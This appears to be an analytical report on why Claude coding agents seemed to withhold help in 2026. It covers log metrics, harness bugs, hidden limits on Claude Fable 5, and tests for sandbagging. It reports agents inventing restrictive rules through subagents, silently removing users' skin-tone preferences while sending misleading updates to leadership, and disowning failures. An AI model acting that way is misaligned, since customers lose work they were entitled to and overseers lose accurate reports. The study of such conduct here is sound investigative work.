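Reads per edit is a rough measure of how much the agent investigates before it changes anything. In the login-token repair, an agent that opens and edits only the file named in the error message has a ratio of 1 and never sees the faulty file. An agent that reads six files before editing has a much better chance of finding the bug.

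The second row counts edits to files that the agent hadn't recently read. The report links these edits to visible damage, such as new code inserted between a function and the comment describing it. An interrupt means that Vanik pressed Escape to stop the agent, usually to correct it.

The report also gives the share of Vanik's prompts that showed signs of frustration, which rose from 5.8% before 8 March to 9.8% afterwards. "Great" became about half as common and "stop" nearly twice as common. The largest change was a 642% rise in the rate of "simplest", a word Vanik used to complain about lazy fixes. Based on the word totals, that is 4 uses in about 319,000 words before 8 March and 19 in about 204,000 after.

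The last measure came from a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs when the agent tries to end its turn. Vanik's hook searched the agent's final message for more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "not caused by my changes". If it found one, it blocked the agent from stopping and prompted it to continue. According to the report, the hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and had not fired before then.

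### Did Anthropic reduce the thinking or hide it?

The report's main claim was about the model's thinking. Between 5 and 12 March, Anthropic gradually stopped sending the text of the model's reasoning to Claude Code. According to the report, this rollout "correlates precisely" with the drop in quality, because someone independently reported the drop on 8 March, the day the share of reasoning that was hidden passed half.

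The report estimated the length of hidden reasoning from signatures, which are strings of characters that the log stores with each thinking block. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, the length of the signature and the length of the thinking had a correlation of 0.971.

| Period | Estimated median thinking per block | Text visible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January–8 February | 2,200 characters | All |
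| Late February | 720 | All |
| 1–5 March | 560 | Nearly all |
| From 12 March | 600 | None |

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News on 6 April under the username bcherny. He said that hiding the text changed only the interface and didn't affect the thinking or its budget. He said it also made answers faster, because the product no longer had to produce summaries of the reasoning. He added that a Claude model reading the stored transcripts might not detect that the thinking was still happening.

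The report's own figures support him on this. Estimated thinking was 560 characters just before Anthropic hid the text and 600 just after, so the large drop came earlier, while all the thinking text was still visible. The report also mentions a test in which a program monitoring network traffic detected no thinking text. We'd expect this if Anthropic's servers were withholding the text. The signatures kept arriving at about the same length.

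The same two figures also fit poorly with Anthropic's later account, because the estimate doesn't fall after 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. Vanik may have already chosen his own effort setting, or the estimate may not detect this kind of reduction. A median over thinking blocks leaves out turns where the model didn't think at all. If a model writes 600 characters of reasoning on every turn and then starts skipping it on half of them, the median is still 600. The median can also fall without any loss of thinking, if the model splits one long passage into several short ones.

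The report also argued that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to load, because the gap in thinking between the best and worst hours of the day had grown from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold. But the best hour, 1am Pacific time, had only 13 thinking blocks. If we drop that hour and 6am, which had 50, the gap is 2.6-fold, the same as before. In March, evenings and nights taken together also had less thinking than working hours, the opposite of what we would expect from the complaints.

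### Problems with the other counts

The rise from 0 to 173 stop-phrase violations is very weak evidence. Vanik added each phrase to the list after an incident in which the agent used it, and the first entry in the hook's log is from 8 March. The report doesn't describe anyone running the finished list over February's messages, so the zero may only mean that the hook didn't exist yet. The report says that the agent never behaved this way in the good period, but it also counts 6 occasions before 8 March when Vanik corrected the agent for disowning a failure, compared with 13 afterwards.

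Running the list over every message since 30 January would be quick, and dividing the matches by the number of tool calls would adjust for the amount of work. The comparison still wouldn't be quite fair, because phrases collected in March will fit March's wording best. Reading random messages from both periods without knowing their dates would produce a better list.

The report's counts of hook violations are also inconsistent. The stated total is 173, but the five categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176. The discrepancy barely affects the overall finding, but it suggests that nobody checked the arithmetic. Some matches probably weren't faults. The hook always treated "pre-existing" as an excuse, based on the rule that all tests had passed before the agent started work. In the discussion under bcherny's reply, one user said that Claude had correctly identified pre-existing bugs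 in their projects.

The good period is also much smaller than the bad one. The report gives the edits without a recent read as counts (72 and 5,028) as well as percentages, which reveals the total number of edits in each period:

$$\frac{72}{0.062} \approx 1{,}160 \qquad\qquad \frac{5{,}028}{0.337} \approx 14{,}900$$

The 1,160 edits in the good period made up 7.1% of its tool calls, so the baseline rests on about 16,400 tool calls, or 7% of the data. At 0.9 interrupts per 1,000 calls, Vanik interrupted the agent only about 15 times. Chance alone doesn't explain the results, because the margin of error on 6.2% would be only about 1.4 percentage points if the edits were independent. But they weren't independent, and a few long sessions on one job that may have needed unusually careful reading could have supplied most of them.

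A longer baseline would have helped, but Vanik says Claude deleted his January logs, which contained much of his work, so his description of January as normal relies on memory and summaries.

February's records look incomplete too, although the report flags only January's. It lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model, and nearly every prompt needs at least one request. The good period's 16,400 tool calls don't fit into 1,498 requests either, unless each request averaged more than ten. The report calculates that requests rose 80-fold from February to March and that their estimated price rose from $345 to $42,121, but neither increase is reliable because so many February requests appear to be missing.

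Vanik also changed how he worked. According to the report, he ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects, although Claw Times quotes Laurenzo describing a "very consistent" environment. His busiest day was 7 March, with 11,721 requests, and he then went back to supervising single sessions. Someone who watches one agent closely will catch more of its mistakes than someone watching ten, so interrupts per tool call could have risen after 8 March even if the agent's work had stayed the same.

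The frustration counts have a different weakness, which is that Claude may have written some of the "user prompts" in Vanik's data. By March, 26% of Vanik's requests came from subagents, which are agents started by another agent. In an analysis of its own staff's Claude Code transcripts, METR (2026) warns that when people use Claude Code to start new sessions, the model's instructions can look just like messages typed by a person.

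Finally, Claude was both the analyst and the model under investigation. It wrote the report partly in the first person and ended it by asking Anthropic to "give me back my ability to think". The report cites Claude's apologies, such as "That was lazy and wrong", as evidence that the model knew better and lacked the thinking budget to check its work. But Claude apologized after Vanik had corrected it, and models readily agree with criticism, so more corrections would produce more apologies whatever had caused the errors.

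The counts of reads and edits are least affected by this, because ordinary code can produce them and anyone with the logs can repeat the calculation. They changed a great deal and in the same direction. The way the agent worked on these projects very likely changed, but the counts can't separate a change in the model from a change in the software or the work.

### Anthropic's three causes

Anthropic published its own explanation on 23 April. It traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. It said that customers who used the models directly through the API weren't affected.

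| Change | Start | End | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Vanik's logs end on 1 April, so the length limit can't explain anything in them, and the bug overlaps with only their last week.

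Anthropic lowered the default effort level to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Anthropic announced the change in a message in the product. When people complained, it first made the setting easier to see, and restored the old default only after most users had left it on medium. It now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

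The bug came from an attempt to save money. Anthropic keeps a temporary copy of each conversation, called a cache, so that it doesn't have to process all of the text again at every step. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired and the next message is expensive. Anthropic decided to delete the older reasoning once, when a user returned to such a session, but a mistake in the code repeated the deletion on every later turn.

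Suppose the programmer goes to lunch halfway through the login-token repair and returns 70 minutes later. The agent can still see that it changed the session code, but it loses its reasons for doing so and soon loses each new set of reasons too. It might undo a correct edit or investigate the same file again. If the programmer sends a message while the agent is using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappears. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowance unusually fast.

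The system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The limit was part of Anthropic's preparation for Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor. Anthropic acknowledges that the extra writing makes the model smarter on hard problems, so it isn't surprising that a strict limit did some harm. When engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, one evaluation showed that the limit had lowered both Opus models' scores by 3%.

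Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were well founded and that the problems came from the harness, not the models. This fits the three causes Anthropic listed: two mistakes in the software and its instructions, and a product decision about how long the model should think.

Anthropic's earlier replies had been less complete. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that when someone asked Cherny whether any other internal change could have caused the decline, he said he knew of none. Anthropic then closed the issue. On 9 April, gu-log's */effort Is Not a Model Switcher* (2026) paraphrased a thread in which Cherny said that every subscriber got the same Opus 4.6 and that the difference was the effort level. The bug was still deleting reasoning from users' sessions that day. Cherny probably answered honestly, since Anthropic needed more than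 a week to find the bug, but users who had already switched to high effort had good reason to feel that nobody believed them. Fortune reports that some felt "gaslit" and several cancelled their subscriptions.

### Why staff and tests missed them

The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so an automated test that starts a session and finishes within an hour can't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One, on how the servers queue messages, ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

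Human and automated reviewers had also approved the faulty code. Anthropic later gave the same code to two of its models to review, along with the other code it depended on. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

The lower effort default did harm that many tests can't detect. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) ran one model on two small tasks at low, medium and high effort, three times each. One task was code with eight planted faults, and the other was ten maths and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks, and the only visible difference was that high effort took longer. Saxton points out that tasks small enough to mark exactly were tasks the model could already do at low effort.

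A test by the software company Latitude suggests another reason. Its model tried to fix one difficult bug at five effort levels, first with the project's tests available and then with them hidden.

| Effort | Solved with tests available | Solved with tests hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| Medium | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| High | 18 of 18 | 1 of 13 |
| Extra high | 18 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
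| Maximum | 18 of 18 | 8 of 13 |

Extra thinking made no difference when the agent had tests to run, presumably because it could keep trying until they passed. Without tests, it had to work out the right answer by itself. An evaluation that provides tests could therefore miss a loss that users notice on work without them. Even the harder version barely separates medium from high effort, the two settings involved in Anthropic's change. Latitude rightly warns that these results cover only one bug.

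Anthropic had tested the length limit internally for several weeks without seeing any decline, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed the 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. If 3% means three percentage points, detecting it would take about four runs of a 500-task benchmark, according to calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues.

The three changes also began on different dates and affected different users, so the complaints looked vague and inconsistent. Anthropic began investigating in early March but couldn't at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by using the product's feedback command or posting examples that others could reproduce. Examples from users were also important during the infrastructure bugs of 2025.

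Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to test every system prompt change on each model, and to release changes that might make the model less capable more gradually. The gradual releases may help most, because users who don't have a change yet form a comparison group. A problem that affects only idle sessions could still escape notice unless someone compares those sessions separately. The promises don't include telling users whenever the system prompt changes. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) had asked for this because they considered it deceptive to publish benchmark scores and then change the prompt behind them.

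### The fall in February

None of this explains when Vanik's agents began to read less.

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Logs begin on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; Anthropic starts hiding thinking |
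| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Reasoning bug begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Logs end on 1 April |

The ratio fell by 4.6, from 6.6 in the good period to 2.0 in the degraded one. It had already fallen by 3.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three causes. Laurenzo's experience also suggests that those causes don't explain the whole drop. In a comment that vibecodehq quotes, she said that no combination of effort settings had stopped the agent from preferring the easiest path.

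Adaptive thinking is the best candidate for explaining the drop in thinking. It lets the model decide how long to think on each turn, whereas earlier the model had a fixed budget. In his first reply, Cherny said it became the default on 9 February and named it as one of two changes that could have reduced thinking. The estimated length of thinking fell by two-thirds between early and late February, which is consistent with that date.

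In a later Hacker News comment, Cherny described more direct evidence from five transcripts of a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. The model had invented a version number for a payment service, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages. It had produced no reasoning on each of those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said the data pointed to adaptive thinking giving too little reasoning to certain turns, and suggested turning it off while the team investigated.

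Skipped reasoning could plausibly cause a real shortfall, since the same model did better on turns where it thought. But the user had chosen those five sessions because they went wrong. We would also need to know how often the model skips reasoning and still gets the answer right. Skipping may be harmless on most turns, such as those where the agent only has to run a test. One user who turned adaptive thinking off reported a huge improvement, but another quickly got more bad answers.

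Anthropic's April explanation doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause, and it doesn't make clear why. Anthropic may have concluded that the effect was small, or it may have considered the problem separate from the complaints it was explaining.

According to Cherny, adaptive thinking arrived with a new model, Opus 4.6, so some of the good period's sessions may have run on an older model that read more files. The new default can't explain the fall from 21.8 to 6.3, which happened before 9 February. The 21.8 figure covers only three days, so it may reflect a short spell of reading at the start of a job.

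A change in the mix of tasks could account for much of the drop in reads per edit. Suppose an agent reads ten files per edit when it is fixing a bug and one per edit when it is writing new code. If 60% of its edits are bug fixes, it averages 6.4 reads per edit. If that share falls to 10%, the average falls to 1.9, even though the agent still reads as many files as before for each kind of edit. Vanik's report doesn't separate edits by type of task.

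Another possibility is that subagents did the reading. If one agent reads the files and another makes the edit from its summary, an analyst could count the edit as unresearched. InfoQ reports that Reddit users had also complained about Claude Code handing work to subagents that run on Haiku, a cheaper model, and that Anthropic's explanation didn't address this. Neither complaint comes with dates that would tie it to mid-February.

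Rerunning old tasks could distinguish between some of these explanations. Vanik or Anthropic could take tasks from early February, restore the files, and run Opus 4.6 on each task several times with adaptive thinking and several times with a fixed thinking budget. If the agent read more files and made better repairs with the fixed budget, adaptive thinking would be at least part of the cause. Running the previous model on the same tasks would show how much the change of model mattered. Anthropic could also check whether reads per edit fell across users generally. The sessions in its study of users' expertise cover these months, and ordinary code could calculate the ratio for each week.

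### How well tool use measures effort

Tool use is likely to reflect effort, because Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* describes the effort setting as controlling how much work Claude decides to do on each turn, and reading files is part of that work. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* lists missed instructions and long tasks that end early as signs of too little effort, which is close to what Laurenzo reported. More reads aren't always better, though. The same article warns that with too much effort a model can reach a correct answer, keep checking, and talk itself out of it.

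The ratio of reads to edits also varies widely between users. Rhizome Lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* covers one other project, in which the agent made 644 reads and 990 edits, or about 0.65 reads per edit. That is a third of the ratio Vanik reported as degraded. The agent also ran 1,372 shell commands, and shell commands can display files without being logged as reads.

The same logs include an error for files the agent hasn't read yet, which suggests Claude Code blocks at least some attempts to edit an unread file. If so, many of the 5,028 edits "without a read" in Vanik's data may have been to files the agent had read too long ago to count. The agent may still have been working from an out-of-date version, but that is a milder problem than editing a file it had never read.

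An absolute threshold, such as three reads per edit, would therefore be useless. The ratio has to be compared within one user's work on one kind of task, including subagents and shell commands. Public data could help show how much the ratio normally varies. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues have released a trace of roughly 4,300 sessions and 430,000 tool calls from their own use of Claude Code and Codex, nearly twice as many tool calls as Vanik's report analysed.

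A developer that tracked the ratio for repeated types of task would have had a reason to look at Vanik's sessions in the week of 16 February, more than six weeks before Laurenzo filed her complaint. The developer would still have had to rerun some of those tasks to find out whether the repairs had got worse.

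## Working out why help was withheld

Suppose the reruns show that the agent could have repaired the login-token test. A safeguard may have interfered, the model may have learned too much caution in training, it may have made a mistake, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Effort settings and harness faults can cause the same failure, but the effort value and version number in the log help identify those. The cause matters because a developer can loosen a safeguard in days, while changing learned caution usually takes more training, and an ordinary mistake may need only a second attempt. Sandbagging would be the most serious cause, since a model that does it with users might also do it in safety tests.

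### Evidence that separates the causes

| Cause | Same request, run again | Same work, different subject | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's limit | Usually the same result | Help returns outside the restricted subject | A disclosure, a log event or a matching release date |
| Learned caution | Often depends on the wording | Help returns when the subject sounds harmless | Sometimes a stated reason |
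| Ordinary error | Some runs succeed | No change | Usually none |
| Sandbagging | Hard to predict | Changes only if the subject affects what the model expects to follow from success | Perhaps an intention in the model's reasoning |

A matched control task requires the same work as the original but differs in one detail. In the login-token case, the investigator could keep the same bug in the same place but rewrite the test to check whether a shop rejects an altered discount code. If the agent repairs the discount version in 18 of 20 runs and the login version in only 6 of 20, the difference must come from the subject matter, because the code is equally hard.

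The investigator then looks up which model answered in the 14 failed login runs. If 12 of them fell back to an older model, the safeguard explains most of the gap. If the original model answered every time and responded with warnings about forged credentials, learned caution is more likely. If the agent had repaired both versions about half the time, ordinary error would be the best explanation.

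A test for sandbagging keeps the code and the subject the same and varies only what the investigator tells the agent about the consequences of success. The mathematics experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe did this by telling a model that a high score would prevent its deployment. If performance falls only when the model is told that success will have bad consequences for it, neither difficulty nor the subject can explain the drop.

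All these comparisons need repeated runs. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes an experiment at Shandong University with five models and three harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning an unchanged setup changed the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks, or about six. Switching to a different harness changed about as many. So a user who gives one job to two models, once each, and sees one fail has learned very little about the cause.

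A disclosure from the developer proves that a limit exists, but not that it affected a particular request. Readers who know about one limit may blame it for unrelated failures. Checking dates can help prevent this, because a limit can't explain a failure that happened before the limit was introduced.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, users could see most of its new safeguards at work, but not the one for requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), that Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and that users would not be told. The possible methods included changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, and using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction.

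Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limits covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards.

A researcher whose training code ran badly would have had no way to tell whether Fable had weakened its answer or made an ordinary mistake. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep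 using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, suggested that the limits would also weaken AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's description of the limits doesn't cover most such work, but because the safeguard was hidden, a medical researcher could not have checked whether it affected their work.

Anthropic apologised the next day and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 and revised the system card on 11 June. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, it said, and Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives.

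That is a real advantage, but it meant that some people got worse answers and couldn't know it. Anthropic warned that the new classifiers might produce more false positives while it refined them. More people may therefore have lost some help because of the change, but they now know about it and can take the request elsewhere. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether.

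### Visible blocks on harmless work

The visible safeguards had already drawn complaints. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that led to a fallback sometimes "comically" broad. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but considered its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

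The 5% figure includes blocks that worked as intended, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also an average over very different users, so a novelist might never see a fallback while a biologist sees one in most sessions. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. These tasks probably resemble security work more often than ordinary requests do.

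At launch, Anthropic expected fallbacks on benign requests to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A later model, Claude Opus 5, falls back on cybersecurity less often than Fable 5. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that the model's checks cover everything it reads, including files, memory and search results. A fallback during the login-token repair could therefore come from an unrelated file in the project, even if the programmer's message never mentioned forgery. An investigator who builds a control task has to keep the other files the same, because changing them may remove the trigger.

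### Why a random sample would miss a rare limit

At 0.03% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 requests contains about three affected ones. About one such sample in 20 contains none. Let $f$ be the share of requests affected and $g$ the fall in their success rate. Even if every affected request would otherwise have succeeded and now fails, so that $g = 1$, the effect on average success is tiny:

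$$f \times g = 0.0003 \times 1 = 0.03 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the usual success rate is 70%, detecting a fall that small would take about 37 million requests in each group, by the approximation for randomised experiments. Reading the requests would hardly help, because a weakened answer contains no refusal or notice, and a system like Clio would delete a cluster of only three requests.

Sampling by topic makes the search far easier. Suppose 0.3% of all requests concern frontier AI development, and the limit affects a tenth of them. A real topic filter makes mistakes, so the last row of the table is for a filter that selects 90% of the on-topic requests and 1% of all others.

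| Sample | Affected requests per 10,000 | Largest fall in success | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 3 | 0.03 points | 37 million |
| Topic selected perfectly | 1,000 | 10 points | 340 |
| Topic selected by the filter | 210 | 2.1 points | 7,400 |

Most of the requests the filter selects are irrelevant, but the investigator still needs about 5,000 times fewer requests than with random sampling. Finding 7,400 requests with the filter would mean screening about 580,000, which a small model could do with little compute.

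Sampling by customer could also work. If almost all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, each sending an average number of requests, the limit would affect about 30% of their requests. One of these organisations could see a large effect in its own logs if it had something to compare them with.

The comparison is harder to find than the requests, because the hidden limits began the day Fable 5 was released, leaving no earlier period without them. Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5. An outsider could measure how much Fable 5 improves on Opus 4.8 in different subjects. If Fable 5 solved 15 percentage points more of the tasks in ordinary machine learning but no more in designing training systems, that would be a reason to suspect a limit, though it wouldn't be proof, because the model might have learned less about training systems.

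The developer does not need this sampling, because its software can record every request it intervenes on and an analyst can count the records. People outside the company learned about the limits on Fable 5 from a paragraph in a 319-page document.

### The accusations of November 2026

The hidden limits lasted about two days, but many researchers remembered them. On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, claimed on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Schirano had become so frustrated that he built DoNotSabotage, a tool that sends Claude's work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon instead. He also called for Anthropic to "be held accountable" (quoted in *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

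A developer known as Astropulse then posted what looked like a confirmation. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), the post compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Astropulse also had Gemini audit other projects and reported that Gemini found "active decisions" by Claude to slow down their tools.

The number of steps in this comparison doesn't show how much training each model received. Each step processes one batch of examples, so if Gemini chose batches six times as large, both models saw the same amount of data. The two AI systems may also have chosen different designs or learning rates. To tell poor choices from sabotage, someone would need to give both systems the same starting code, run each several times, and repeat the exercise on equally difficult work outside machine learning.

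Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, made the most detailed accusation. He says that Claude removed members' skin-tone preferences from the company's software and interfered with a model that estimates IQ. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the timeline that Kozloski assembled from Claude's logs, Slack messages and code changes.

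| Date | What happened, according to Kozloski |
|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer asked Claude to benchmark every stated preference about looks, including skin tone. |
| 20 October | The machine-learning lead asked Claude to include ethnicity in the attraction model, and Claude agreed. An hour later, a planning subagent labelled ethnicity a protected trait and blocked it unless leadership approved. Another subagent soon extended the block to skin tone. |
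| 22 October | Claude noted that the block would stand unless the lead objected, then left skin tone out of a shortened update to leadership. It later told an engineer that these preferences should stay, while a subagent was removing them. |
| 19 November | Claude drafted an update confirming that all stated preferences worked. |

Keeper estimates that the software silently discarded preferences about looks for roughly 6.5% of the members who wrote them. If the excerpts are accurate and complete, those members did lose help. A unit test that Kozloski shared suggests that the loss had more than one cause. When a member asked for light skin and blue eyes, the software dropped the whole entry, including the eye colour. Caution about race might explain why it dropped the skin tone, but the lost eye colour looks like an ordinary programming error.

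Keeper's audit also used a Gemini model, Gemini 4 Neon. If an auditing model finds a faulty line of code, anyone can run a test to confirm the fault. Its opinion about why another model wrote that line is much weaker evidence, especially if the user has asked it to look for sabotage. A fairer audit would mix code from Claude, Gemini and human programmers, remove the names, and count the "active decisions" the auditor found in each.

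### Anthropic's explanation

Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He said that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it made for itself during a long task. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and said Anthropic was working to reduce the problem in future models.

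This explanation fits Kozloski's timeline well. The restriction followed a sensitive subject, began with a subagent's own label, and became stricter as other subagents built on it. Keeper could test the explanation by restoring the project to its state on 20 October, deleting the rule and running the task again. If Claude's own rule caused the omission, the skin-tone preferences should usually come back.

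Overcaution doesn't fully explain the misleading updates, though, because an agent can be cautious about race and still tell the customer what it has left out. Claude may have cut the reference to skin tone only to shorten the message. If it knew that the preferences no longer worked and deliberately hid this, the behaviour would count as sandbagging under a broad reading of "deliberate underperformance", even if the motive was to prevent discrimination. The published excerpts don't make clear what the model knew when it wrote each update, because different subagents did different parts of the work.

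Many readers were also uneasy about a dating app that filters people by race and IQ. Even so, a customer has good reason to prefer an open refusal to a silent omission, which leaves them believing that the feature works. If the model refuses openly, the customer can argue, change the product or use another tool.

### What training limits can explain

Anthropic had disclosed a different kind of limit when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic had held back improvements during training in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development (quoted in Breunig, 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*). Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas such as improving language model architectures and optimising kernels (the small programs that do most of the calculation on AI chips).

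Anthropic said it doesn't alter these abilities while the model is answering users. It does use visible fallbacks to Opus 5 for a few topics in this area, such as writing kernels for certain unusual chips. Arbus made the same distinction in his first reply to Schirano, writing that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time".

A training limit doesn't necessarily create held-back capability. If Fable 5.2 never learned to write better kernels, no prompt or effort setting will produce them, and the shortfall is zero in every setup that uses this model. But if the training suppressed a skill the model already had, a little further training on unrelated examples might bring it back. Anthropic's phrase about limiting "advances" suggests that the model never learned the skill, but only experiments on the model could confirm this.

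The disclosure therefore explains some disappointing results but not others. Breunig points to a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a rival model, as we might expect if the training limits worked. The disclosure wouldn't explain Fable 5.2 repeatedly doing worse than Opus 5.5 on the same kernels. It also can't explain Keeper's October changes, which came before Fable 5.2 was available and had nothing to do with building language models.

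### An experiment with matched tasks

Du's *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) tested part of the accusation directly. Du gave Claude Code the same programming tasks with different descriptions of what the code was for. One version contained only the task. Another added that the code would become training data for a new model, and a third also added that no human would review it. Du later added a version stating that a senior engineer would check every line.

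The main tasks came from KernelBench, where the agent has to write faster kernels for parts of a neural network. A kernel passed only if it compiled, gave correct results on new inputs and ran faster than the original. Du ignored what the agent said about its own success.

At first the result looked like withholding. An early account, らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026), quotes Du's finding that the pass rate fell from 0.92 with the plain task to 0.69 with the unreviewed training-data version. When Du repeated the experiment on 36 other network designs, the fall shrank to 7%, with a confidence interval from a 25% fall to an 11% rise.

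The time limit may explain much of the original gap. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, reports that the first experiment stopped every session after 20 minutes, which affected the versions unevenly. With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten kernels passed under every description, but sessions with the unreviewed version ran 25% longer and took 22% more turns, perhaps because the agent checked more. A session that normally takes 18 minutes would then take 22.5 minutes and score zero under the 20-minute limit.

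Du points out that sandbagging would normally mean less work, not more. That is reasonable evidence against the idea that Claude gives up when it is told it is helping to train a new model. But a model could work longer and still do worse, so the pass rate is better evidence than the length of the session.

On a second task, Claude Code had to find a bug that Du had planted in a small language model's training script. It succeeded in all 162 sessions, so the task was too easy to reveal a modest difference. Every version of both tasks also involved machine learning. If Claude did equally poor work on all machine-learning code, comparing the descriptions wouldn't detect it. Detecting it would require control tasks of similar difficulty from another field.

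The study had covered 855 sessions by early December, but each was a short, separate job. It therefore provides little evidence about Kozloski's case, in which Claude's rules built up over days.

### Initiative and apologies

Breunig suggests that the complaints arise because developers train agents to act without asking too many questions, so the agents make many choices that nobody requested. Users call a choice initiative if they agree with it, but one they dislike can look like incompetence or sabotage. This explanation requires neither a hidden limit nor a plan by the model.

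He describes this happening in his own experiments, where a passing remark would lead Claude to change several variables before the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and rerun the experiment. His written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and with models whose safety training had been removed. This suggests that neither Anthropic's policies nor learned caution is the main cause, although it is one person's experience and he gives no counts.

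Breunig's explanation accounts for silent changes better than for stopping early. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, cites Anthropic's system card as reporting that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. That rate is high enough to take seriously, and Fable users could see the same behaviour because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. But the rate doesn't show why the model quit. If it quit just as often on long tasks in other fields, the cause would more likely be a general lack of persistence than reluctance to do AI research. The test tasks may also be much harder than the work people usually request, so 63% isn't a reliable estimate of how often users' research sessions end this way.

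Schirano's complaint included Claude's admission that "it was a mistake". Breunig argues that such admissions prove nothing, because a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for a good decision. If it apologises 95% of the time whether it made an honest choice or deliberately sabotaged the work, the apology doesn't change the odds of sabotage. Claude's apologies in Vanik's logs from the spring had the same weakness.

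Asking a model why it did something can still be useful. Breunig says the answer often points to a forgotten instruction hundreds of lines earlier. The investigator can delete that instruction and rerun the task, which tests the explanation without relying on the model's account of itself.

### Could usage data reveal sandbagging?

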